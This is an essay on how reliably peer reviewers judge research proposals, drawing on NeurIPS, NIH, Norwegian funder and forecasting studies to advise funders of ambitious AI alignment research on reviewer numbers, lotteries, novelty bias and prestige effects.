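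Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that all 25 applications had won NIH funding, some at once and others after revision. The reviewers therefore had to separate excellent applications from good ones, which is harder than spotting bad ones. Similarly, in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of the weaker cases, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because, when few applications pass, two reviewers will agree on many rejections by chance.

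The best experiments on whole committees come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of submitted papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees made opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on 882 papers from 2021 and found that the committees disagreed on 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%.

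The 23% disagreement rate understates how much the committees differed over accepted papers. In both years, about half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other. The authors' names were hidden from the 2021 reviewers, so reputation can't be the main explanation. When the organisers asked the senior reviewers in charge of the split papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline, 45% supported their own committee's decision, and 7% said the other committee had been right.

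The two NeurIPS committees agreed less the more selective they were. If each had accepted only the 16% of papers it was surest about, it would have rejected 63% of the other's choices. For the 3% of papers picked for special presentations, that figure was 89%. UK AISI's Alignment Project shortlisted about one applicant in eight. If its reviewers agreed no better than the NeurIPS committees, a second set of reviewers might have replaced about two-thirds of that shortlist. This extrapolation from papers to proposals is rough, and the real figure could be higher because reviewers of a paper can see its results.

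More recent evidence suggests that the problem has persisted. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses public scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers from 2017 to 2025. The rate showed no reliable trend, even though submissions grew about 24-fold. The method somewhat underestimated the disagreement when Huang tried it on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

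### How many reviewers would be enough

The standard remedy for noisy judgements is to average several of them. Suppose that each score consists of a part on which reviewers in general would agree and a part peculiar to one reviewer. Let r be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the common part. Averaging over k independent reviewers leaves the common part as it was and divides the variance of the peculiar part by k. The reliability of the average, meaning the share of its variation that comes from the common part, is then

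reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), analysed data from four Norwegian funders that had collected about 135,000 reviews. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 at one foundation to 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. The funders used an average of 3 to 5 reviewers per application, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. They would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

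TASTE doesn't report r, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. If scores follow a normal distribution, two reviewers will rank a random pair of proposals in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Agreement of 53% then implies that r is about 0.09, so a reliability of 0.7 would require 23 reviewers. This is only an illustration, since sampling error alone could move the 53% by about five points either way. Eight reviewers would be enough if agreement were 58%, but if it were 50%, r would be zero and no number of reviewers would reach 0.7.

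| Reviewers per proposal | r = 0.09 (TASTE, illustration) | r = 0.18 (lowest Norwegian funder) | r = 0.29 (highest Norwegian funder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 23 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The formula also gives reason to doubt a higher estimate of r. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in NeurIPS scores was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. That would make r about 0.5, so the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should have had a correlation of 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies an r of about 0.3, close to the best Norwegian result. Reviewers on the same committee may look more reliable than they are because they influence one another. Huang found signs of this at ICLR, where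 reviewers can see each other's scores before finalizing their own.

Experts disagree about how many reviewers a funder should use, and small funders often struggle to find even two. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes an NIH simulation on more than 80,000 applications that put the ideal number at four. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008) calculated in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* that four was far too few for the precision NIH wanted in its scores.

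Adding a second reviewer helps very little when r is this low. Baig and colleagues found that averaging a strongly confident researcher's score with a partner's gave 57% agreement, compared with 59% without averaging. The formula predicts a gain of only a point or two, which is too small to detect in their 44 comparisons, so this result isn't evidence against averaging.

Assigning 23 reviewers to each ambitious alignment proposal would be impractical. The commenter on LessWrong guessed that only a few dozen people can evaluate such proposals, and if so, one application would occupy most of them. A funder could instead start with three reviewers and add more only for proposals near the cut-off, where an extra opinion is most likely to change the decision.

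### Discussion, expertise and better reviewers

In the NIH replication, discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between different panels was −0.05, which is no better than chance.

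A funder that sees only one panel will learn of the 0.67 but not the −0.05. The result at NeurIPS was similar but milder. The correlation between its two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 after the first reviews to 0.586 after weeks of author replies and reviewer discussion involving thousands of people.

Discussion is still useful for correcting mistakes. A reviewer who overlooked a paragraph or an earlier paper can quickly learn of it from someone who noticed it. Funders can keep that benefit by collecting written scores before the meeting and asking anyone who changes a score which new fact or argument persuaded them. If the only reason is that a senior colleague was enthusiastic, the original score is probably better evidence.

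Baig and colleagues recommend matching proposals more closely to reviewers' specialities, since so many disagreements came from different empirical expectations. This is sensible, but evidence from other fields is discouraging. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialist reviewers to agree more than general panel members, but found about 15% more disagreement among the specialists. Funders may send the most complicated applications to specialists, which would explain part of the difference. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* likewise found that pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed no better about which applications to fund.

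Specialists probably make fewer elementary mistakes, but they also know more reasons why a method might fail, and may belong to rival schools that disagree about which reasons matter. In alignment, a specialist in debate and a specialist in interpretability could both fully understand a proposal and give it very different odds of success. A funder who asked for their reasons, and didn't just average their scores, would learn from the disagreement which assumption to test first.

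Improving the reviewers themselves looks less promising. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing reviewers' habitual harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how individual reviewers read particular applications. They also cite a review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training, which found no clear evidence that any method worked. More thorough reviews were associated with slightly less disagreement, about 6%.

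Reviews are hard to judge too, which makes it difficult for a funder to identify its best reviewers and rely on them. At NeurIPS 2022, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, asked people to rate the quality of reviews, and found that the raters disagreed with each other about as much as reviewers do about papers. In a randomised trial, they also padded some reviews with repetition and filler, and the padded versions scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

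By contrast, a large study by Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assessed applications to a European fellowship and training scheme. Pina and colleagues suggest that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. If nearly all reviewers give nearly every proposal a high mark, the marks will be close together but won't help much in choosing between proposals. One of the Norwegian funders, for example, had the smallest differences between reviewers' scores but also the lowest reliability.

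### Drawing lots

When scores can't separate two proposals, a funder can choose between them at random. Pier and her co-authors recommend that reviewers remove the weaker proposals and the funder draw lots among the rest, according to UW–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*. *Research Funding* argues for a similar lottery at NIH, on the grounds that reviewers are poor at ranking the better applications. New Zealand's Health Research Council already awards its Explorer grants for unconventional ideas by lottery among applications that pass an initial check.

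How much quality a funder loses by using a lottery depends on how many proposals go into it. In this example, a funder has 100 proposals and money for 10. Three reviewers score each proposal, with the r of 0.09 from the TASTE illustration, so the average score has a reliability of only 0.24. A proposal's quality is the average score that a very large number of reviewers would give it, and both quality and scores are assumed to follow a normal distribution. The table shows how much better the ten winners would be than the average proposal, in standard deviations of quality.

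| How the funder picks ten winners | Average quality of the winners |
|---|---|
| The ten highest scores | 0.86 |
| The five highest scores, then five drawn from the next ten | 0.82 |
| Ten drawn from the top 20 | 0.68 |
| Ten drawn from the top half | 0.39 |
| Ten drawn from all 100 | 0 |

Even very noisy scores are worth using. If a funder removed only the clearly weak proposals and drew lots among the whole top half, it would lose more than half of what the reviewers contributed. A lottery confined to proposals near the cut-off would lose almost none of it. It also saves the panel from arguing over differences that its scores can't support, and leaves less room for members to favour people they know. The funder can truthfully tell applicants who lose the draw that luck decided it, and they may be readier to apply again.

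The hard part of running a lottery for ambitious proposals is deciding which ones to enter. A threshold based on average scores, like the Long-Term Future Fund's, can exclude bold ideas that divide reviewers. A funder that wants to give such ideas a chance could admit any proposal that at least one reviewer strongly supports in writing, provided no one has found a fatal error. The funder would then need to limit the number of places in the lottery, or it would gradually replace the reviewers' judgement.

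## Whether reviewers can foresee which ambitious projects will work

Funders treat reviewers' scores as forecasts. The scores' predictive validity is how well they match later results, and disagreement among reviewers limits it. If individual reviewers' quirks are unrelated to how a project turns out, the correlation between the average score and the outcome can't exceed the square root of the average's reliability. In the TASTE illustration, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.24, so the limit is about 0.49. The actual correlation may be far lower, since reviewers can also agree on something false. Measuring it requires carrying out the projects and comparing the results with the scores.

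### Ideas that researchers carried out

The most direct test is *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). It started with research ideas that experts had already scored without knowing their source. Human researchers wrote some of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, factual accuracy and safety, and each was meant to be carried out within three months.

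Si and colleagues randomly assigned 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out. The researchers could adjust the experiments but not the core method. Each then wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing who or what had come up with the idea. Because strangers did the work, an author's skill at carrying out an idea could not affect the result, so the early scores were forecasts about the method.

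| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers had preferred the AI ideas on every measure. After the projects were completed, the AI ideas scored lower on every measure, although with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. It is well established that the AI ideas' scores fell much more steeply. But that result concerns a model from 2024, and a funder should care more about what happened within each group.

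The average effectiveness of the human ideas hardly changed between the two reviews, but reviewers had almost no idea which ones would prove more effective. The correlation between the effectiveness reviewers expected from a human idea and the effectiveness later reviewers saw was 0.02. For AI ideas it was 0.17. For the overall score, the correlations were 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. The AI ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to disappoint them more (−0.32).

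These correlations are imprecise. With 19 human ideas, the true correlation for effectiveness could lie between about −0.44 and 0.47. Only one person carried out each idea, so a weak experimenter could have made a good idea fail, and the reviewers of the finished papers must have disagreed among themselves. The study is good evidence that reviewers can't reliably tell from a written idea whether it will work, but they may still have a modest ability to do so that the study was too small to detect.

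The reviewers' comments help explain the poor forecasts. Before the projects were carried out, many reviewers assumed that the method would succeed, and they often scored how good the result would be if the project worked, leaving out the chance that it would. One wrote that an idea for reducing social bias was "pretty hard to predict", and that it would make a solid paper if the experiments went well. Afterwards, almost all reviewers discussed whether the method had beaten the alternatives. They also noticed weak comparisons, missing analysis and heavy computing requirements, which hardly anyone had raised earlier.

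Some problems appeared only when a person tried to follow the plan. One AI idea required a dataset that didn't exist. Six others included evaluations by human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. In one of these, the planned work with native speakers had been a major reason for the high excitement score. Leaving out the six ideas didn't change the main results.

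*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), which supplied the ideas, had also asked reviewers to score feasibility. Human ideas averaged 6.6 out of 10 and AI ideas 6.3. Feasibility scores barely correlated with overall scores (0.10), while excitement scores correlated very strongly (0.85). As in TASTE, a high overall score was little indication that experts thought a project was practical.

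Nobody scored feasibility again after the work, but the projects' outcomes suggest how reviewers can misread the word. Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish, and only one stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out. The others had personal reasons. Nearly every idea was feasible in the sense that a competent person could run the experiments. Yet the average effectiveness of the finished projects fell between "mostly ineffective" and "mixed results" on the review form. A funder that wants to know how likely a project is to reach its stated result has to ask for that probability explicitly, because a reviewer who sees only the word "feasibility" may check only the timetable and budget.

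### Choosing between two ideas

Comparing two ideas should be easier than scoring one because the reviewer needs no absolute standard. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed experts two methods with the same goal and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answers came from published papers. The experts were 25 language processing researchers, five for each of five topics, including alignment. They judged 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each.

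The majority of the five experts chose the better method in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Individual experts sided with their group's majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between conference reviewers. That comparison overstates how much the experts agreed, because five people tossing coins would side with their own majority 69% of the time, only slightly less often than the experts did.

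Wen and colleagues also combined the answers of the most accurate expert on each topic, which raised the score to 60%. But they chose those experts using the same 45 pairs they scored them on. If five people guess at random on nine pairs each, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is no evidence that some experts have a special talent for this.

With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be from about 35% to 63%. Wen and colleagues also describe the pairs as a challenging subset of their data, and experts might do better on ordinary pairs or with more time. But grant reviewers rarely have much longer to spend on each method, and they must judge methods nobody has tried yet.

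Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of relevant papers. It chose correctly in 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), seven more than the experts' majority vote, and in 77% of a larger set of 1,585 pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than guessing. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the trained system. It also did well on pairs in which the more mathematical idea had lost, which the experts often got wrong.

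A harder trial used the unpublished projects from the execution study. The system had to predict whether each new method would beat its baseline, and it was right in 21 of 33 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is promising but weak. All these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may need less training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) continued this work by training much smaller models on idea pairs from public leaderboards.

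A trained system of this kind could help a funder compare two proposals for short experiments, but it would be much less useful for a programme like Resolution's. The training depends on thousands of past comparisons with a clear winner, and no leaderboard shows which mathematical assumptions will matter for aligning a superintelligent system. Published papers are also a biased source of training examples, because methods that fail completely are seldom published.

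### Review scores and later citations

Grant agencies have far more data, though their measures of success are cruder. The largest analysis is *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015), which Science in the Classroom reprints with notes for students in *Does peer review choose the best science?* Li and Agha followed 137,215 research project grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. Each application had a percentile score from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). They counted the papers each grant supported within five years, the citations to those papers, and related patents.

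Li and Agha first compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten points, was associated with 19.6% fewer citations and 8.8% fewer publications. Reviewers could have produced this pattern without reading the proposals, just by giving good scores to productive scientists. So Li and Agha next compared applicants with similar publication records, and the differences shrank to 15.2% and 7.4%. Also adjusting for degrees, experience, earlier grants, institution, gender and ethnicity barely changed them, to 14.8% and 7.3%.

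About three-quarters of the link between scores and citations therefore remained after these adjustments. This is the best evidence that reviewers learn something from a proposal that they couldn't learn from the applicant's CV. It isn't conclusive, because the reviewers knew who the applicants were and may have heard things about them that aren't on a CV. Well-known scientists may also attract more citations for work of the same quality. Li and Agha think prestige is unlikely to explain much, because the result changed little when they added measures of it.

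Reviewers' scores were best at predicting exceptional successes. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22.1% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1% of their year, and 14% fewer patents. But after controlling for the applicant's record, scores had no detectable relationship with how many papers ended up in the bottom fifth for citations, so on this measure reviewers showed no ability to screen out weak work.

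That looks encouraging for ambitious proposals, which depend on rare large successes. However, 44% of these grants were renewals, so the reviewers could often see results from the same project. NIH applicants also usually work in fields with a long record of similar studies. Alignment reviewers often have neither earlier results nor such a record to judge from.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data but concluded that the scores predict productivity poorly. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. If you pick one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant has the better score only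 about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

The two analyses are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations, and the standard deviation was 574. Before any adjustment, a score one standard deviation worse went with 18.6% fewer citations, which is about 54. In standard deviations of citations,

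54 / 574 ≈ 0.094, and 0.094² ≈ 0.009.

So the effect that Li and Agha report, 18.6% more citations, amounts to about 0.9% of the variation, close to what Fang and colleagues found. The extra citations are a considerable gain for an agency that awards thousands of grants, but a panel choosing between two good proposals would do only slightly better with the scores than by flipping a coin.

The 1% probably understates what reviewers know, because Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of the award. Older grants have had more time to collect citations, and citation habits have changed, but neither reflects the reviewers' skill. They note that some of these changes could also have made the scores look better than they were. Fang and colleagues would still, too, let the agency choose among the top fifth of applications by lottery or according to its own priorities.

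### What happened to the rejected proposals

Neither analysis includes rejected applications. Li and Agha had a good reason to leave them out, because money itself helps scientists produce papers. If funded applicants did better than rejected ones, nobody could tell whether the reviewers had chosen well or the grants had paid for more work. But leaving out rejected applications creates two problems.

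First, scores will look less informative than they are. Tall people have an advantage in basketball, yet height predicts little among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Suppose scores and outcomes follow a normal distribution and the correlation between them across all applications is 0.2. Among the best-scored fifth, the correlation would be about 0.095, so the share of variation in outcomes that scores explain would drop from 4% to 0.9%. A result like that of Fang and colleagues is therefore compatible with reviewers having a modest ability to judge applications in general. Citations don't follow a normal distribution, so these figures are only a rough guide.

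The second problem matters more for ambitious research. If reviewers had consistently rejected brilliant but strange proposals, neither analysis would show it. Li and Agha consider this unlikely because, among funded grants, those with better scores tended to produce more top papers. That reasoning assumes the pattern continues below the cut-off, where unusual ideas would end up if reviewers misunderstood them. A small piece of evidence points the other way. Programme staff made exceptions to fund some grants with scores worse than 50, about 1% of the funded total, and these produced more citations than their scores would suggest. Staff picked them by hand, so they don't represent rejected applications in general, but they do show that reviewers missed some good ones.

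Alignment funders could collect better evidence than NIH has. Some of the 700 or so teams that the Alignment Project rejected after the first form will have found money elsewhere, and UK AISI could compare their results with the reviewers' scores. Funders could also choose by lottery among proposals near the cut-off, which would let them see how those with slightly lower scores perform on the same money.

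### Which way the errors lean

Random errors make a funder miss some good projects of every kind, but a consistent bias against unfamiliar ideas would particularly harm ambitious proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for such a bias in a real competition for research on hormone-related disease at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 junior and senior researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10. Reviewers didn't know who the applicants or the other reviewers were.

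To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal standard keywords from the index of medical research, and Boudreau and colleagues counted the pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in an earlier paper. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, and the penalty for novelty came mainly from the most novel fifth. A straight-line estimate, which misses this pattern, put the most novel proposals 2.7 points below the least novel.

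Nobody can assign novelty at random, so other differences between the proposals might explain part of the penalty. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for each proposal's subject, length, references and authors' publications, and adding further details about the authors made no difference. The reviewers never saw the authors' names, so anonymising review can't remove a penalty of this kind.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers scored proposals close to their own research about a point lower than the most distant ones. Random assignment makes the cause of this second effect much clearer. Reviewers probably noticed more flaws in proposals close to their own work. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores moved them by an average of 32 places out of 150, and these experts seemed to be better judges of the strongest proposals.

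At an alignment fund, a specialist in learning theory might give one theory proposal a 6 while a generalist gives another a 7, and the one-point gap could come entirely from how much each reviewer knows. To avoid putting proposals read by the best-qualified reviewers at a disadvantage, a funder should have the same mix of specialists and generalists read every proposal, or compare each score with what that reviewer usually gives to work at a similar distance from their own field.

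Sharing scores can make reviewers even more cautious. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in medical research competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After each reviewer scored a proposal, the experimenters showed them other scores, either higher or lower than theirs, and let them revise. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. In their comments, those who had seen lower scores looked for more weaknesses, while those who had seen higher scores more often just expressed confidence in their first opinion.

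For example, suppose two reviewers give a bold proposal 8 and 4, and both give a modest one 5.8. The bold proposal leads on average, 6 to 5.8. The reviewers then see each other's scores for it. If the enthusiast lowers their score by 1.5 points and the critic raises theirs by 0.5 (both numbers are invented), the bold proposal's average falls to 5.5 and it loses, although neither reviewer has learned a new fact about it. This is another reason to collect written scores before any discussion.

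The evidence is mixed on whether novel proposals divide reviewers. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader argue in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so agencies that simply average the ratings fund fewer of them. But Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for the most novel proposals were lower than for the rest and no more spread out. If that also holds in alignment, a rule that accepts any proposal with one strong supporter will help fewer bold ideas than its advocates hope, because many of those ideas won't have one.

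Reviewers can also be too optimistic. In the execution study, they greatly overrated the AI ideas, which they had also considered more novel. Perhaps they were generous because they weren't giving away money and had little to lose. Another possible explanation is that the AI ideas were unusual only on the surface. A new combination of familiar prompting tricks is easy to understand and may sound exciting, whereas a reviewer may not even be able to follow a proposal from outside the existing literature. A funder could easily overrate the first kind of proposal and underrate the second in the same round.

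### When it is right to mark novelty down

Reviewers who give very novel projects lower scores aren't necessarily biased, because such projects probably do fail more often. Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges in its register of trials that reviewers may have taken these lower success rates into account. Boudreau and colleagues also say they can't rule out that novel projects have worse results on average. They never followed the 150 proposals to see which ones worked, so their experiment shows that reviewers gave novel proposals lower scores, but not how much lower the scores should have been.

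Reviewers are often right to give a novel proposal a lower feasibility score. A method unlike any before it has higher method risk than one that has already worked on a similar problem, and a reviewer who estimates a 10% chance of success for the first and 50% for the second is doing what the funder asked. The reviewer makes a mistake if the 10% estimate also lowers their judgement of how much success would matter. Boudreau's reviewers had to rate a proposal's impact on patients, care or research with a single number, so we can't tell whether they lowered their estimate of its chance of success or of its value if it succeeded.

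Innovation Growth Lab points out that if funders reject novel projects, nobody runs the experiments, and science loses the benefit of trying a wider range of approaches. Even accurate scores leave out this loss. Suppose that ten unfamiliar methods each have a 5% chance of working, and that they succeed or fail independently. A reviewer would be right to say that each will probably fail, yet there is a 40% chance that at least one would work. This gives the funder a reason to decide in advance how much money to spend on long shots, and then to choose the best of them. It doesn't justify inflating reviewers' estimates, because the funder still needs to tell a 5% chance from a 0.5% one.

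### What funders found when they checked their own forecasts

Open Philanthropy has long asked its staff for probabilities. An employee who recommends a grant can add predictions to the internal write-up, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers 2,850 of these predictions from all the organisation's areas, not just AI, of which staff had by then marked 743 as true or false.

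He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, modestly better than always saying 50%.

Two skills contribute to the score. The first is calibration, which means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Staff were well calibrated except on events they considered more than 90% likely. Those happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. The second is resolution, the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't. Staff scored 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 0.25, roughly what a forecaster would get by sorting events into two equal groups, one of which came true 69% of the time and the other 31%.

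This level of skill is more useful than the NIH analyses might suggest, but the events were easier to foresee than a scientific result. Staff chose which events to predict, and many concerned hiring, new offices or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Such predictions bear mainly on execution risk. Staff also usually judged whether their own predictions had come true, and nearly half of the predictions already due had not yet been judged. Most predictions took seconds or minutes to write, so more effort might have improved them.

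Judging ambitious proposals depends on how accurate low-probability forecasts are. When staff gave events a chance of 10% or less, their forecasts averaged 6%, but the events happened 12% of the time. Prieto doesn't treat this as a clear error, and it may well be luck. But a funder who gives a project a 6% chance of success when the true chance is 12% undervalues it by half, and would need many forecasts to discover the mistake.

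The Long-Term Future Fund never published numerical forecasts that outsiders could check, so the researcher Nuño Sempere compared the results of its grants with what the fund had hoped for. According to the fund's *April 2019* (2019), the larger of the two rounds he examined paid $875,150 to 21 grantees; the managers chose them by voting independently and then discussing the results. About two years later, Sempere searched for each grantee online and sorted 23 of the grants by outcome in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021).

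| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 met or exceeded expectations. The success rate was 48% if all six unknown cases were failures and 74% if all were successes. Sempere at first assumed that grantees with nothing online had produced nothing, but when he followed up, he found that some had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. His most general observation was that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do better.

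The review was deliberately quick, and one person made all the judgements. It also covered projects other than research. One success was a YouTube channel about AI alignment, whose new videos averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before the grant. Another was a community centre in Moscow that had managed to stay open. These results provide little evidence about whether the managers could recognise a good theory of alignment.

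To judge whether the fund chose well, one has to compare the results with the probabilities its managers had in mind when they made the grants. Even a perfect count of successes isn't enough, because a fund that backs only safe projects can easily succeed 90% of the time, while one that backs very ambitious projects may do excellent work even if nearly all of them fail. Sempere at first found the success rate disappointing, then noted that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

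That comparison takes a very long time for ambitious projects. Suppose a funder backs 60 independent projects, as many as the Alignment Project did, and believes each has a 6% chance of full success. If that estimate is right, the funder should expect between three and four successes on average, but about one time in eight it would see one or none. If the true chance were only 2%, it would still see two or more about a third of the time. After a round of grants and several years of waiting, the funder might not know whether its estimates were three times too high.

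A funder would learn more, and sooner, from forecasts about smaller steps. A reviewer could estimate the chance that a team proves its first theorem within six months, or that a training method still works on a model ten times larger. Many of these events have probabilities closer to 50%, so a few dozen forecasts are enough to identify a reviewer with poor judgement. Someone other than the person who recommended the grant should decide whether each predicted event happened.

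## What an author's name does to a reviewer's score

Well-known researchers get better scores than unknown ones, but they may also do better work, so the difference alone is weak evidence that names affect scores. To isolate the effect of the name, researchers have had reviewers judge the same text under different names or with no name. Almost all of these experiments used papers or research summaries, not proposals. They can show that a name changes a score, but measuring prestige bias also requires knowing how good the work was, because the bias is only the part of the change that goes beyond what the author's standing truly predicts about the work's quality.

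### The same paper under another name

In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) took 12 published articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments. They replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three of the articles. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for "serious methodological flaws".

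The result is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because nobody resubmitted the articles under their original names for comparison. These journals rejected about 80% of submissions, and random decisions at that rate would reject at least eight of the nine articles about 44% of the time. A fairer comparison is NeurIPS, where similarly selective committees would have rejected 63% of each other's choices. At that rate, at least eight of the nine would be rejected about 10% of the time. The invented names may well have hurt the articles, but ordinary disagreement among reviewers could explain much of the result.

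In 2016, Kanu Okike and colleagues compared reviewers who saw the authors' names with reviewers who did not. They wrote a fake manuscript for an orthopaedics journal about communication and safety during surgery, and put five subtle errors in it (Retraction Watch, *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities*, 2016). The supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Sixty-two reviewers saw their names and 57 did not. Of those who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not (Medical Xpress, *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige*, 2016). Reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods more highly, but they were no better or worse at finding the errors.

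*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest effect. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, co-wrote a finance paper. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, but both worked at the same institute, so the institution could not affect the comparison. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Different copies of the manuscript named Smith, Inoua or nobody as the author, and no version was online. The table gives the recommendations of the 313 reviewers whose invitations had not named an author.

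| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's name lowered the share of rejections by about 26 percentage points, and Inoua's raised it by about 17.

The penalty may be smaller in ordinary single-blind review. Huber and colleagues sent other reviewers an invitation that named Inoua, and those who accepted were milder than reviewers who saw his name only on the manuscript, perhaps because people who expect to dislike an unknown author's work decline to read it. The experiment also used only one paper and an extreme contrast between authors, so it shows how large the effect of a name can be rather than its usual size.

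### Hiding names across a journal or conference

Trials with many papers give a better idea of the usual effect. *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports a two-year trial at the *American Economic Review* that hid the authors' names on about half of 1,498 submissions. Referees were more critical when they couldn't see the names, and the journal accepted fewer of those papers.

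Largent and Snodgrass (2016), in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, report that hiding names made little difference to authors from top or low-ranked universities. It hurt authors from universities just below the top and those outside academia, and in some of these groups the acceptance rate was more than seven percentage points lower. They point out that editors' judgement matters most for these middle groups. The result for authors outside academia suggests that anonymity doesn't always help outsiders.

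*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports a trial at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and let only one group see authors' names and institutions. Nearly all of the 500 papers got two reviews from each group. The researchers used the scores from reviewers who couldn't see names as a measure of quality, then asked how much more often the other reviewers favoured papers by certain authors than papers of the same quality by other authors.

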